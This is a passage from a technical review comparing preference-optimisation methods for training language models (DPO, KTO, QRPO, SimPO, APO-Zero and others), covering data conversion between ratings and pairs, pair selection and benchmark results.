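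| Method | Average share of test cases passed |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 18.8% |
| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

QRPO did best, although its lead over DPO is small for a test of about 110 problems. The published error bars of 1 to 2 points reflect repeated sampling from the trained models, so they don't cover variation from the choice of problems or from retraining. REBEL's result is harder to explain, because it used the size of the score differences yet did worse than DPO, which used only their direction. Having scores was therefore not enough for an advantage on this task.

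The chat experiments gave each method the same budget of learning rates, values of beta and data sources. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
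| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

QRPO has the highest or joint highest figure in every column. It is well ahead of DPO for Llama on UltraFeedback but has no advantage for Mistral on the same data. On Magpie-Air, a dataset of synthetic chats, QRPO used a single reference sample per prompt, so every quantile was either 0 or 1. The training signal was therefore only whether each response did at least as well as one answer from the starting model. The two Magpie-Air columns support pointwise training towards a fixed target, but they provide little evidence about the value of detailed scores.

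The reward model in these experiments, ArmoRM, was built to resist the usual preference for long answers. Matrenok and colleagues found that longer responses tended to have higher implicit rewards in the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air with DPO and SimPO, but found no such trend with REBEL and QRPO. They suggest that converting ArmoRM's scores to preferences loses its correction for length.

The UltraFeedback result complicates that account. AlpacaEval's length correction lowered the win rate of QRPO's Llama model from 65.6% to 49.8% and raised that of DPO's from 34.3% to 39.4%. Since the judge favours long answers, the drop suggests that the QRPO model had learned to write them. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that ArmoRM still favours longer responses when they are unlike those it was trained on.

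The QRPO paper did not compare QRPO with DRO, which had no public implementation, or with KTO. The evidence for QRPO's advantage therefore covers only methods that use pairs.

### Training a scorer on ratings or comparisons

A developer whose only data is logged human ratings can still use QRPO by first training a reward model on them. For a long time it was unclear whether ratings were good training data for a reward model, because researchers rarely had both ratings and comparisons of the same responses.

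Wang and colleagues used their two sets of annotations to train reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some predicted the helpfulness rating by regression. Others learned from comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, either in its ordinary form or multiplied by the strength of the preference. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

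| Training data and loss | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings, regression | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, scaled by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then comparisons scaled by strength | 93.7% |

Ratings and comparisons gave similar results once the loss for comparisons included the strength of each preference. The standard error of a single score is about half a point, so the 0.3-point gap between ratings and comparisons scaled by strength could be due to chance, as could the 0.7-point gain from combining them. Comparisons without strength did worst, which is consistent with strength being useful information, though it had no clear effect when Wang's team added it to DPO.

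Wang and colleagues also cleaned the comparisons more than the ratings, removing the 10% of pairs on which annotators differed most and another 22% with no overall preference. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 for the raw comparisons to 0.88 for the final set, compared with 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings. On these figures, comparisons look more reliable than ratings, but only after the pairs that were hardest to judge were removed.

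Regression reward models predict scores that mostly stay within the range of the training ratings, which the dataset codes from 0 to 4, so a 3 means "mostly helpful" on any prompt. Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt, so a score of −5 could belong to a good answer to one prompt and a bad answer to another. The final Bradley-Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench.

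REBEL and QRPO can use either kind of reward model, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the score differences that REBEL uses or the quantiles that QRPO uses. DRO can too, if its value network learns the constant. A fixed cut-off, such as keeping only responses that score above 3, works only with the regression model.

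## Converting one form of feedback into another

A developer with ratings can use DPO or KTO, because a short script can turn the ratings into pairs or labels. Every such conversion discards information, and some also add judgments that no annotator made. Suppose four responses to the egg question are rated 9, 8, 4 and 3 out of 10. Below, "the 8" means the response rated 8.

### From ratings to pairs

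Four different ratings imply six ordered pairs, and developers use several rules to choose among them.

| Rule | Pairs it produces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 9 > 3 | The 8 and the 4 |
| Best against a random other | 9 > 8, 9 > 4 or 9 > 3, each a third of the time | Two of the four responses |
| All pairs | All six | No response |
| Gap of at least 2 | 9 > 4, 9 > 3, 8 > 4, 8 > 3 | The order within 9 and 8, and within 4 and 3 |

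All four rules discard the size of the gap between ratings, so ordinary DPO gives a pair rated 9 and 8 the same target as a pair rated 9 and 3. A developer who stores the ratings with the pairs can recover the gap. *iREPO* (2024), for example, uses the two scores to calculate a graded preference instead of recording only which response won.

Pairs with a gap of one point may be mostly noise. In *Peering Through Preferences*, one person's rating on a 7-point scale differed by 1.08 points on average from the rounded average of three other people's ratings. If the 9 and the 8 each come from a single annotator, another annotator could easily reverse them. Requiring a minimum gap removes such pairs, but it also removes every prompt whose responses are about equally good.

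A prompt whose responses all get the same score yields no preference pair, whatever rule is used to choose pairs. *BEACON* (2025), which samples up to 16 responses per prompt and ranks them with a reward model, excludes such prompts from DPO training. These ties should be rare with a reward model's decimal scores but are common with pass/fail checks, which remove most of the hardest problems from the data because every response fails.

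### How UltraFeedback becomes a set of pairs

UltraFeedback Binarized contains pairs, not binary labels. Its creators made it to train the Zephyr chat model. According to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), they took the response with the highest GPT-4 score as the preferred one and drew the rejected one at random from the other three. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. The pairing leaves two of the four scored responses to each prompt unused, or about 122,000 responses in the training set.

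In the egg example, this rule has a one-in-three chance of producing 9 > 8. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) applied several rules to the UltraFeedback prompts, drawing responses from its own pool of models, and reports these average scores:

| Rule | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.94 |
| Best against worst | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.32 |

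The UltraFeedback rule improves the preferred response, but the gap in quality between the preferred and rejected responses is no wider than for two responses picked at random. In a random pair, the rejected response is the worse of the two. Under the UltraFeedback rule it can be the second best of four, which raises the average quality of the rejected responses too. *ActiveUltraFeedback* warns that even when the preferred response is good, the model learns little from the pair if the rejected response is also too strong.

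### Which pairs train best

The most direct test of the score gap's effect comes from image generation. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) generated four images per prompt, scored them with a reward model and ran DPO on different selections from the six possible pairs. Training on the pairs with the largest gap was fastest and produced the best final model. Training on the pairs with the smallest gap did worst, and training on all six fell in between. It is uncertain whether the same order holds for text, but the explanation that small score differences are often noise would apply there too.

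For text, *AIR* (2025) examined the level of the scores as well as the gap between them. It grouped pairs by the score of the preferred response while keeping the distribution of gaps similar. Training on pairs whose preferred response scored 8 or more gave results 9.35 points higher across its benchmarks than training on pairs where it scored 6 or less, and 17.1 points higher on Arena-Hard. This suggests that a pair scored 9 and 8 is more useful than a pair scored 4 and 3, although DPO's loss treats them identically. The quality of the preferred response still matters because each training step pushes up its probability.

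*AIR* also favours a moderate gap, which seems to conflict with the image result. The number of responses may explain the difference. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 4 responses are about 2.1 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 3.5 for 16 responses and 5.0 for 100. Pairing the best response with the worst is therefore fairly mild for UltraFeedback, which has 4 responses per prompt, but extreme for a developer who samples 100, where the worst may be a response the model almost never writes.

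*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) separates the choice of pair from the number of samples. For each prompt, it selects the responses with the highest and lowest rewards and those closest to five fixed points: the mean, and one and two standard deviations to either side. These seven responses can form 21 kinds of pair, and the paper trains a DPO model on each kind. Four ratings are too few for this design because no set of four can include a value two standard deviations from its own mean. The 9 and the 3 are each only about 1.2 standard deviations from theirs.

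Other selection rules use more than the score. *DCRM* (2025) found that datasets with higher values on its measure of pair quality tended to train better models, so it selects the candidate pair with the highest value. When each comparison costs money, a developer may also have to choose pairs before anyone has judged them. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random choice with an uncertainty-based method in online DPO, under the same labelling budget. As the title suggests, a developer should try random choice before a more complex method.

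For the egg prompt, these considerations favour the pairs 9 > 4 or 9 > 3. Adding 8 > 4 and 8 > 3 is also reasonable, but none of the considerations gives much support to 4 > 3.

### From ratings to labels

With a fixed threshold of 7, the responses scored 9 and 8 become desirable and those scored 4 and 3 undesirable. The labels lose the order within each half, but in this example they sensibly separate the high scores from the low ones. Raising the threshold to 9 gives the 8 the same label as the 3. Jung and colleagues applied a similarly strict rule, counting only a helpfulness score of 5 out of 5 as a thumbs-up, so a 4 received the same label as a 1.

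A threshold that works for one rater may fail for another. In *Peering Through Preferences*, human raters and GPT-3.5 Turbo each scored about 80% of responses above 4 out of 7. But the humans often gave a 7, while GPT-3.5 did so less than 5% of the time and mostly gave 5 or 6. A rule that accepted only a 7 would therefore label many responses desirable from the human ratings, but almost none from GPT-3.5's.

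The alternative is a separate threshold for each prompt, such as the average rating of its responses. For the egg prompt the average is 6, and the labels stay the same as with a fixed threshold of 7. On harder and easier prompts they change:

| Ratings | Desirable with a fixed threshold of 7 | Desirable with the prompt's average as threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 4, 3 | 9, 8 | 9, 8 |
| 5, 4, 2, 1 | None | 5, 4 |
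| 10, 10, 8, 8 | All | Both 10s |

The fixed threshold preserves absolute quality, but it lets the prompt predict the label, which is the problem that Jung and colleagues' reweighting corrects.

Using each prompt's average rating as the threshold avoids the problem, because every prompt then has both labels unless all its ratings are equal. This removes the part of the ratings that all responses to a prompt share, just as subtracting the policy's average log-ratio removes log Z(x). But it can also label a 5 desirable on one prompt and an 8 undesirable on another, and a developer who wants the model to stop producing mediocre answers may not want to promote the 5. It also requires ratings for several responses per prompt, because a single response's rating always equals the average.

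Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest keeping some of the lost detail by giving more weight to extreme scores. If the threshold is 6 and each weight is the score's distance from it, the 9 and the 3 would each get a weight of 3, and the 8 and the 4 would each get a weight of 2. A response rated 6.1 would get a weight of only 0.1, so the exact position of the threshold would matter less.

### From pairs to labels

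To train KTO on paired datasets, Ethayarajh and colleagues treated every preferred response as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable. They call this assumption "naive" and expect a more careful method to work better.

Converting a preference pair for KTO labels the preferred response desirable and the other undesirable. If the two responses deserve quality scores of 9 and 3, both labels are right. If they deserve 9 and 8, the 8 is labeled undesirable, and KTO lowers its probability just as it would for a 3 with the same log-ratio. If they deserve 4 and 3, the 4 is labeled desirable, and KTO trains the model to write more responses like it. The annotator only compared the two responses, so the conversion adds the judgment of absolute quality.

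Converting a comparison between responses rated 9 and 8 into KTO labels can falsely mark the 8 as undesirable. DPO also pushes the 8 down when it trains on the original pair, but its loss can fall even if the 8 becomes more likely, as long as the 9 gains more. KTO's loss for the 8 falls only if the 8 drops relative to the reference point, so the false label affects KTO more than the original comparison affects DPO.

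These errors may be frequent in UltraFeedback, since the usual rule for choosing its rejected responses often picks decent ones. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports that the rejected responses scored 3.81 on average, less than a point below the preferred ones. KTO still matched or beat DPO on data converted this way in Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments, so the conversion can be useful despite the mislabelling.

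Using all six pairs corrects some of the errors. Each response then appears three times, and its labels depend on how many comparisons it wins:

| Response | Desirable labels | Undesirable labels |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |

The majority label is now correct for all four responses. With equal weights, the net push on the response rated 8 is upward and a third as strong as it would be with three desirable labels. But the labels still measure only rank within the prompt. Responses rated 10, 9, 9.5 and 8.5 would receive the same labels, so two excellent answers would end up labeled undesirable.

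Splitting pairs has one advantage over real thumbs-up data. Every prompt has equal numbers of desirable and undesirable responses, so the label can't be predicted from the prompt alone, and Jung and colleagues' reweighting is unnecessary.

A more careful conversion needs an estimate of absolute quality. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to score single responses, using only pairs as training data. The reward model is a language model that writes criteria for the prompt, then judges each response against them several times. A judgement of the preferred response is rewarded if its score is above the rejected response's average, and a judgement of the rejected response is rewarded if its score is below the preferred response's average. For example, if the preferred response is scored 8 and 6 and the rejected response 5 and 7, the averages are 7 and 6, so only the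 judgements that gave 8 and 5 are rewarded.

A developer could apply a threshold to the resulting scores to get labels that are not simply wins and losses. But the comparison in the training signal cannot determine the overall level of the scores, because adding a point to all four would leave the rewards unchanged. That level has to come from the written criteria and from what the language model has already learned about good answers.

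The published results do not show how well that works. With Qwen3-8B as the base, Jian and colleagues' model scored 84.3 on RewardBench, below the 86.3 of a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. On RM-Bench, which has harder variants, it scored 78.7 and the Bradley-Terry model scored 70.3. Both benchmarks test only whether a model can identify the better response in a pair, not whether an 8 on one prompt means the same as an 8 on another. If the data collection can still be changed, asking annotators whether each response is acceptable would be simpler.

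### From labels to pairs

If the responses scored 9 and 8 are labeled desirable and those scored 4 and 3 undesirable, pairing each desirable response with each undesirable one gives 9 > 4, 9 > 3, 8 > 4 and 8 > 3, the same four pairs that the minimum-gap rule selected. The conversion introduces no false preferences, provided the labels are correct and all annotators applied the same standard.

Converting binary labels into preference pairs works only for prompts that have both a desirable and an undesirable response. If 90% of a model's responses are desirable, 18% of prompts will have one of each when there are two responses per prompt, and 34% will have at least one of each when there are four. The remaining prompts are those where the model is inconsistent, so the paired dataset contains little about tasks the model always gets right or always gets wrong. If each prompt has only one response,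 as in most product logs, there are no pairs at all.

Pairing a good response to one prompt with a bad response to another does not solve this, because log Z(x) no longer cancels. For the hard and easy prompts from the discussion of KTO, a correct response to the hard prompt and a wrong response to the easy one have log-ratios of +4.6 and −9.9 at the optimal policy, a gap of 14.5 nats. A correct response to the easy prompt and a wrong response to the hard one have a gap of only 5.5 nats. The difference in reward is 1 in both cases. DPO would treat the 9-nat difference between the gaps as a difference in response quality, when it comes from the difficulty of the prompts.

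A developer with one label per prompt therefore has to obtain a second response. That response also has to be judged, because a new answer from the same model is not necessarily better than one that got a thumbs-down. A person can compare the two, or a reward model can score both. Jung and colleagues mention earlier methods that let the language model compare its own responses, or that automatically treat its responses as the rejected ones. The automatic rule needs no judge, but it creates a false preference whenever the model's new response is as good as the response it is paired with.

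### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Turning ratings into pairs assumes that annotators would have made the same choices if they had compared the responses directly. *Peering Through Preferences* tested this assumption with responses sampled from Alpaca-7B. People and GPT-3.5 rated responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and separately compared them in pairs, with the option to call them equal.

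| | People, 500 comparisons | GPT-3.5, 42,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| "Equal" in one form only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ties account for most of the reported disagreement of nearly 60% between ratings and comparisons, but agreement is still poor. If the two were unrelated but each kept its own share of ties, they would still agree about 33% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5. In about a third of the human cases where both forms showed a preference, the preferences were opposite. A developer who converts such ratings into pairs and discards ties should expect many of the remaining pairs to contradict a direct comparison.

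At least for people, the form of the question may not be the main cause of the disagreement. Thirteen annotators gave the ratings and thirteen others made the comparisons, so differences between people also contribute. *Peering Through Preferences* measures agreement among people who all made comparisons, giving half credit when only one side says "equal", and finds 62.7%. By the same measure, the human ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time. The two figures are not quite equivalent, because the first compares one person with three and the second compares two sets of pooled verdicts, which ought to agree more. The form probably still has some effect, but ordinary disagreement over close calls could account for much of the 60%.

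That explanation does not apply to GPT-3.5, which gave both the ratings and the comparisons. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons also disagreed half the time.

Annotators seem to rate a response differently when they can see the alternative. In 58% of 500 cases, rating two responses side by side implied a different preference from rating them separately on the same scale. This may be why ratings and comparisons matched well in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, whose annotators saw both responses each time. GPT-4 saw all four responses together when it gave UltraFeedback's aspect scores, so pairs derived from those scores should be closer to direct comparisons than pairs derived from isolated ratings.

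The quality gap also matters, since the pairs on which ratings and comparisons agreed had larger differences in rating than the others. This was a hard test because five samples from one small model are often about equally good. Zheng and colleagues found much closer agreement for GPT-4, but their answers came from models of very different strength. A direct comparison would probably confirm the 9 > 3 pair from the egg prompt but might not confirm 9 > 8. On-policy data also comes from a single model, so it is likely to contain many close pairs like 9 > 8.

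It is less clear how annotators judge responses differently when rating and when comparing. According to the abstract of *Peering Through Preferences*, annotators rated denser responses higher but favoured accuracy when comparing. But in an example in the main text, annotators comparing responses favoured the denser one, and those rating them penalised it, so a developer can't rely on a simple correction for density when converting one form into the other.

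The disagreement carries over into models trained on the judgements. *Peering Through Preferences* trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B. When people compared the results with responses from an older OpenAI model, the win rate was 33.9% without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the responses instead, the gains over using no reward model were 5.0 points with the ratings model and 4.3 with the comparisons model. The study concludes that each kind of evaluation favours models trained on the same kind of feedback. However, with 553 prompts, the 0.7-point difference under ratings is well within sampling error, so only the comparisons model's advantage under comparisons has much support. Converting the ratings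 into pairs before training the reward model did not remove the inconsistency.

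## Model quality when methods share the same data

A developer with preference pairs can use them directly with DPO, or split each pair into a desirable and an undesirable response for KTO. Two large comparisons support different choices. In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In a 2026 conference paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight methods by the same procedure and found that pairwise objectives such as DPO's tended to beat pointwise ones, the group that includes KTO.

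### KTO's lead over DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion on a mixture of three human-feedback datasets. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with the ones that would have served as SFT targets. After SFT, KTO and DPO did about equally well at every size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference.

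The most striking gap appeared in a second experiment, which trained the Mistral-based Zephyr-β-SFT on UltraFeedback, as did the tests of KTO's components. TyDi QA, in the last column, tests question answering in several languages.

| Model | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 | 36.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 36.5 |
| ORPO | 36.5 | 47.5 | 5.0 | 38.5 |
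| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 | 31.2 |
| KTO with z0 = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 | 29.0 |

KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K is hard to attribute to chance, because it would be about 2.7 standard errors even if the test had only 200 problems. On TyDi QA, however, KTO lost 5 points while DPO held steady.

Human judges favoured KTO more clearly than GPT-4 did. Annotators compared responses from two Mistral 7B models, one trained with KTO and the other with DPO, with the dataset's own responses on 214 prompts for each model. The KTO model won 72.9% of its comparisons and the DPO model won 62.1%, a significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant.

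### Eight methods under one tuning procedure

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with SFT on UltraChat, a dataset of about 208,000 synthetic conversations, and then trained it on UltraFeedback pairs. For most methods, they tried at least six values of beta and three or four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

The eight methods were DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO, NCA, Cal-DPO, ASFT and APO-Zero. Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO) adds two squared-error terms to a DPO loss to pull the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses towards fixed targets. ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) applies binary cross-entropy to each response's log-odds, the quantity that ORPO compares between responses. APO-Zero, a variant of anchored preference optimization, is closely related to KTO.

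| Method | Objective | Averages over length | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 10.27 | 2.6 | 4.14 |
| DPO | Pairwise | No | 26.82 | 19.0 | 5.31 |
| IPO | Pairwise | No | 28.18 | 19.1 | 5.22 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | Yes | 27.65 | 21.5 | 5.31 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | Yes | 28.25 | 20.9 | 5.52 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | No | 23.15 | 17.3 | 5.16 |
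| NCA | Pointwise | No | 23.21 | 15.1 | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | No | 23.19 | 15.2 | 5.14 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | Yes | 20.82 | 13.5 | 4.96 |

Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on all three benchmarks. If the type of objective made no difference, the four pairwise methods would take the top four places by chance once in 70 times (p = 0.014, the smallest value this permutation test can produce). The test may overstate the evidence a little because it assumes the eight methods are unrelated, whereas DPO, SimPO and ORPO all apply the same logistic loss to a difference in scores.

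Length normalisation doesn't explain which methods did well. SimPO, ORPO and ASFT all average log-probabilities over a response's tokens, but SimPO and ORPO did well while ASFT did worst. DPO and IPO also did well, and they don't average.

The study leaves out KTO, but APO-Zero can stand in for a simplified version of it. APO-Zero's loss for a pair is

> APO-Zero loss = −σ(implicit reward of preferred response) + σ(implicit reward of rejected response)

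In KTO with z0 at 0 and both weights at 1, the preferred response contributes 1 − σ(its implicit reward) to the loss, and the rejected response contributes 1 − σ(−its implicit reward), which equals σ(its implicit reward). The total is APO-Zero's loss plus 1. In the running example, with implicit rewards of +0.2 and −0.3, KTO's loss is 0.876 and APO-Zero's is −0.124. The added 1 doesn't affect training, and neither method averages over length, so training on complete pairs gives the same updates with both, apart from an overall scale.

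The last row of the earlier table is therefore APO-Zero under another name. In that table, it beat DPO by 4.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 9.5 on GSM8K. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs, DPO beat APO-Zero by 3.7 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.7 on Arena-Hard, where each score has a margin of error of nearly 2 points. The same two losses ranked in opposite orders, so the estimate of z0 can't be the main reason for the conflict, though adding that estimate might still improve APO-Zero somewhat.

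The pairwise advantage also depends on the model and the task. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise method again beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, although SimPO led Cal-DPO by only 0.6 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. On Llama 3.2 3B, the average pairwise lead was 1.4 points on Arena-Hard (p = 0.014), 0.5 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 (p = 0.057) and close to zero on MT-Bench (p = 0.443).

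When the 3B model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and the eighth, ASFT, won 87.2%. APO-Zero had the highest win rate at 92.6%, but with 500 test posts, its lead over DPO (91.2%) is within sampling error.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained two Qwen2.5 models on 52,864 pairs of worked maths solutions and tested them on six sets of problems with checkable answers, so the scores didn't depend on a judge's preferences. At 7 billion parameters, DPO had the best average of the eight methods (30.2%) and APO-Zero the worst (28.4%), but the ranges for pairwise and pointwise methods overlapped. At 14 billion, the pairwise methods averaged 31.5% to 32.8% and the pointwise ones 30.8% to 31.0%. On GSM8K alone, the larger model scored 87.3% with DPO and 87.2% with APO-Zero, so the pointwise loss showed none of the advantage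 it had in the Mistral experiment.

### Why the two studies disagree

The Mistral experiments are the best place to look for the cause, because the two teams used nearly the same setup. Both trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback after SFT on UltraChat. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' runs, DPO raised the plain AlpacaEval 2 win rate only from 6.4% to 7.8%. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs, every pairwise method, including DPO, raised it from 3.6% to above 18.4%. Differences in judging and sampling make the absolute win rates hard to compare, but they are unlikely to explain a gain ten times as large.

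The most likely cause is beta. Ethayarajh and colleagues used 0.1 for both DPO and KTO, but the later study found that DPO worked best on Mistral at 0.005. With beta at 0.1, the weight on a pair's gradient falls to 9% of its starting value by the time the gap between the two log-ratios reaches 30 nats. With beta at 0.005, the weight is still at 93% at that gap. The learning rates were much closer, at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁷. In the early comparison, KTO therefore probably beat a version of DPO that had barely begun to change the model's chat responses.

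KTO wasn't well tuned in that comparison either, because it ran at DPO's default learning rate, which is usually too low for KTO. Even the recommended KTO settings may not suit chat benchmarks. Llama 3 8B, trained with SFT and then KTO at a beta of 0.05, had a length-controlled win rate of 10.6% on AlpacaEval 2. APO-Zero reached 23.2% on the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B with a beta of 0.003. The base models and other training details differ, so this is only weak evidence that both kinds of loss do better with a much smaller beta when the goal is a high chat win rate.

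Tuning can affect results more than the choice of loss does. The published version of ASFT has no beta, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1. When Gorbatovski and colleagues let beta vary, ASFT's win rate rose by 43.4 points on summarisation and by 8.3 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model. The average gap between pairwise and pointwise methods on the same AlpacaEval 2 test was 5.1 points. Researchers who tune their own method but run the baselines at default settings can easily find a difference of this size.

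The later search has its own weaknesses. On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO did best at the highest learning rate tried and APO-Zero at the lowest, so either might improve outside that range. Each method's reported score also comes from its best run on the benchmark itself, which inflates all the scores. A single lucky run doesn't explain the ranking, though, because the pairwise methods still scored higher when Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each method's three best runs (25.7% to 27.1%, compared with 20.3% to 22.8% for the pointwise methods).

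The choice of benchmark explains another part of the conflict. KTO's largest lead was on maths after training on general chat data, which the 2026 study doesn't test. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, used the same starting model and dataset and also found that KTO did especially well on GSM8K. But they kept beta fixed, as Gorbatovski and colleagues point out. Neither study shows whether DPO with a smaller beta would match KTO on GSM8K. KTO may also preserve or improve reasoning during chat training, which AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard would not measure.

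The human evaluation is somewhat at odds with the 2026 results, which rely on model judges for chat quality. It covers only one DPO model and one KTO model trained with untuned settings, so it can't overturn those results. But it is a reason not to assume that a lead of a few points on AlpacaEval 2 means users prefer the model.

### The cost of learning prompt offsets

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the pairwise advantage to how each kind of loss treats a prompt offset, which shifts the scores of both responses by the same amount. A pairwise loss does not change with the offset. A small offset changes a pointwise loss by the offset times the sum of the loss's two slopes, one for each response.

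For binary cross-entropy on implicit rewards, that sum is

> σ(implicit reward of preferred response) + σ(implicit reward of rejected response) − 1

The sum is zero only when the two rewards are equal and opposite. In the running example, with rewards of +0.2 and −0.3, it is −0.02. After both log-ratios fall by 10 nats, the rewards are −0.8 and −1.3 and the sum is −0.48. Because the sum is negative, training can lower the loss by raising both rewards equally, which does not widen the gap between them.

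According to this explanation, a model has limited capacity, and a pointwise loss uses some of it to adjust the level of each prompt's scores, leaving less for pairs that the model still orders wrongly. The pointwise loss also keeps pushing the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down on pairs that are already easy. A pairwise loss does not directly constrain the level the two scores share, so more of the model's capacity can go to the gap between them.

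This theory predicts a difference only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity to both adjust the offsets and learn the rankings. On a very hard one, it has too little to make much progress on the offsets, so pointwise training wastes less effort on them. Gorbatovski and colleagues count summarisation as easy for the 3B model, and UltraFeedback as hard for the 3B model but intermediate for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. That matches their results, but they have no independent measure of difficulty. If the 3B model had shown a gap on UltraFeedback and the 8B model none, they could have fitted the same theory by counting the first case as intermediate and the second as easy.

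To test the mechanism directly, they built an artificial ranking problem. Each of 2,000 examples had one number representing the prompt and two representing the quality of its responses. In one version, they added 0.9 to both quality scores whenever the prompt number was below 0.5. This offset did not change which response was better. They then trained neural networks with one to eight hidden units to score the responses, repeating each setting with 1,000 random seeds.

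Without the added offset, all the losses ranked the responses equally well. With it, the results depended on the size of the network:

- With one hidden unit, the accuracies of the pairwise and pointwise methods largely overlapped.
- With three, the pairwise methods were more accurate, while the pointwise methods removed more of the offset from their scores.
- With more than four, all the methods reached similar accuracy.

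The experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can produce a gap that appears and then disappears as capacity grows, but it can't show that this happens in a language model. The small networks receive the response's quality as an input and only have to output a score. They don't generate text, and their scores don't have to correspond to probabilities that sum to one.

The trained language models partly support the explanation. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores lay between prompts rather than between the two responses to a prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, this share was larger after pairwise training than after pointwise training, as the explanation predicts. The results for the 3B models were mixed. The 8B result shows that pointwise training reduces offsets, but not that this reduction lowers the win rate.

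A more controlled experiment kept the score the same and changed only how the loss used it. One score was a reshaped version of SimPO's average log-probability, from a method called AlphaPO. The other came from a version of DPO with a different measure of divergence, the forward KL. The figures are average accuracies over the six maths sets:

| Score and model | Pairwise loss | Pointwise loss |
|---|---|---|
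| AlphaPO, Qwen2.5 7B | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| AlphaPO, Qwen2.5 14B | 31.6% | 29.2% |
| Forward KL, Qwen2.5 7B | 26.7% | 26.4% |
| Forward KL, Qwen2.5 14B | 28.4% | 27.5% |

The standard deviation across random seeds is 0.2 to 0.4 points, so the 7B differences mean little and the AlphaPO difference at 14B is the clearest. These results support the claim that comparing scores works better than judging each score alone, at least on paired data, but they don't show why.

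### Noisy and contradictory feedback

Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when preferences are consistent and contain little noise, and KTO to do better when annotators make mistakes or contradict one another. One reason is that KTO tends to ignore extreme examples, which may be mislabelled.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B and the other 40% prefer B. DPO's loss is lowest when its modelled probability that A wins is also 60%. That fixes the ratio of the two responses' probabilities under the best policy. If p is the share who prefer A, then

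> policy(A) / policy(B) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/beta) × reference(A) / reference(B)

With p at 0.6 and beta at 0.1, the first factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 (4 nats), so DPO raises the odds of A over B by at most a factor of 58. At its optimum, the trained policy is more likely to write B, the response most annotators rejected, only if the reference model favoured B by more than 58 to 1. For example, if the reference model was 100 times as likely to write B as A, the trained policy is still 1.7 times as likely to write B.

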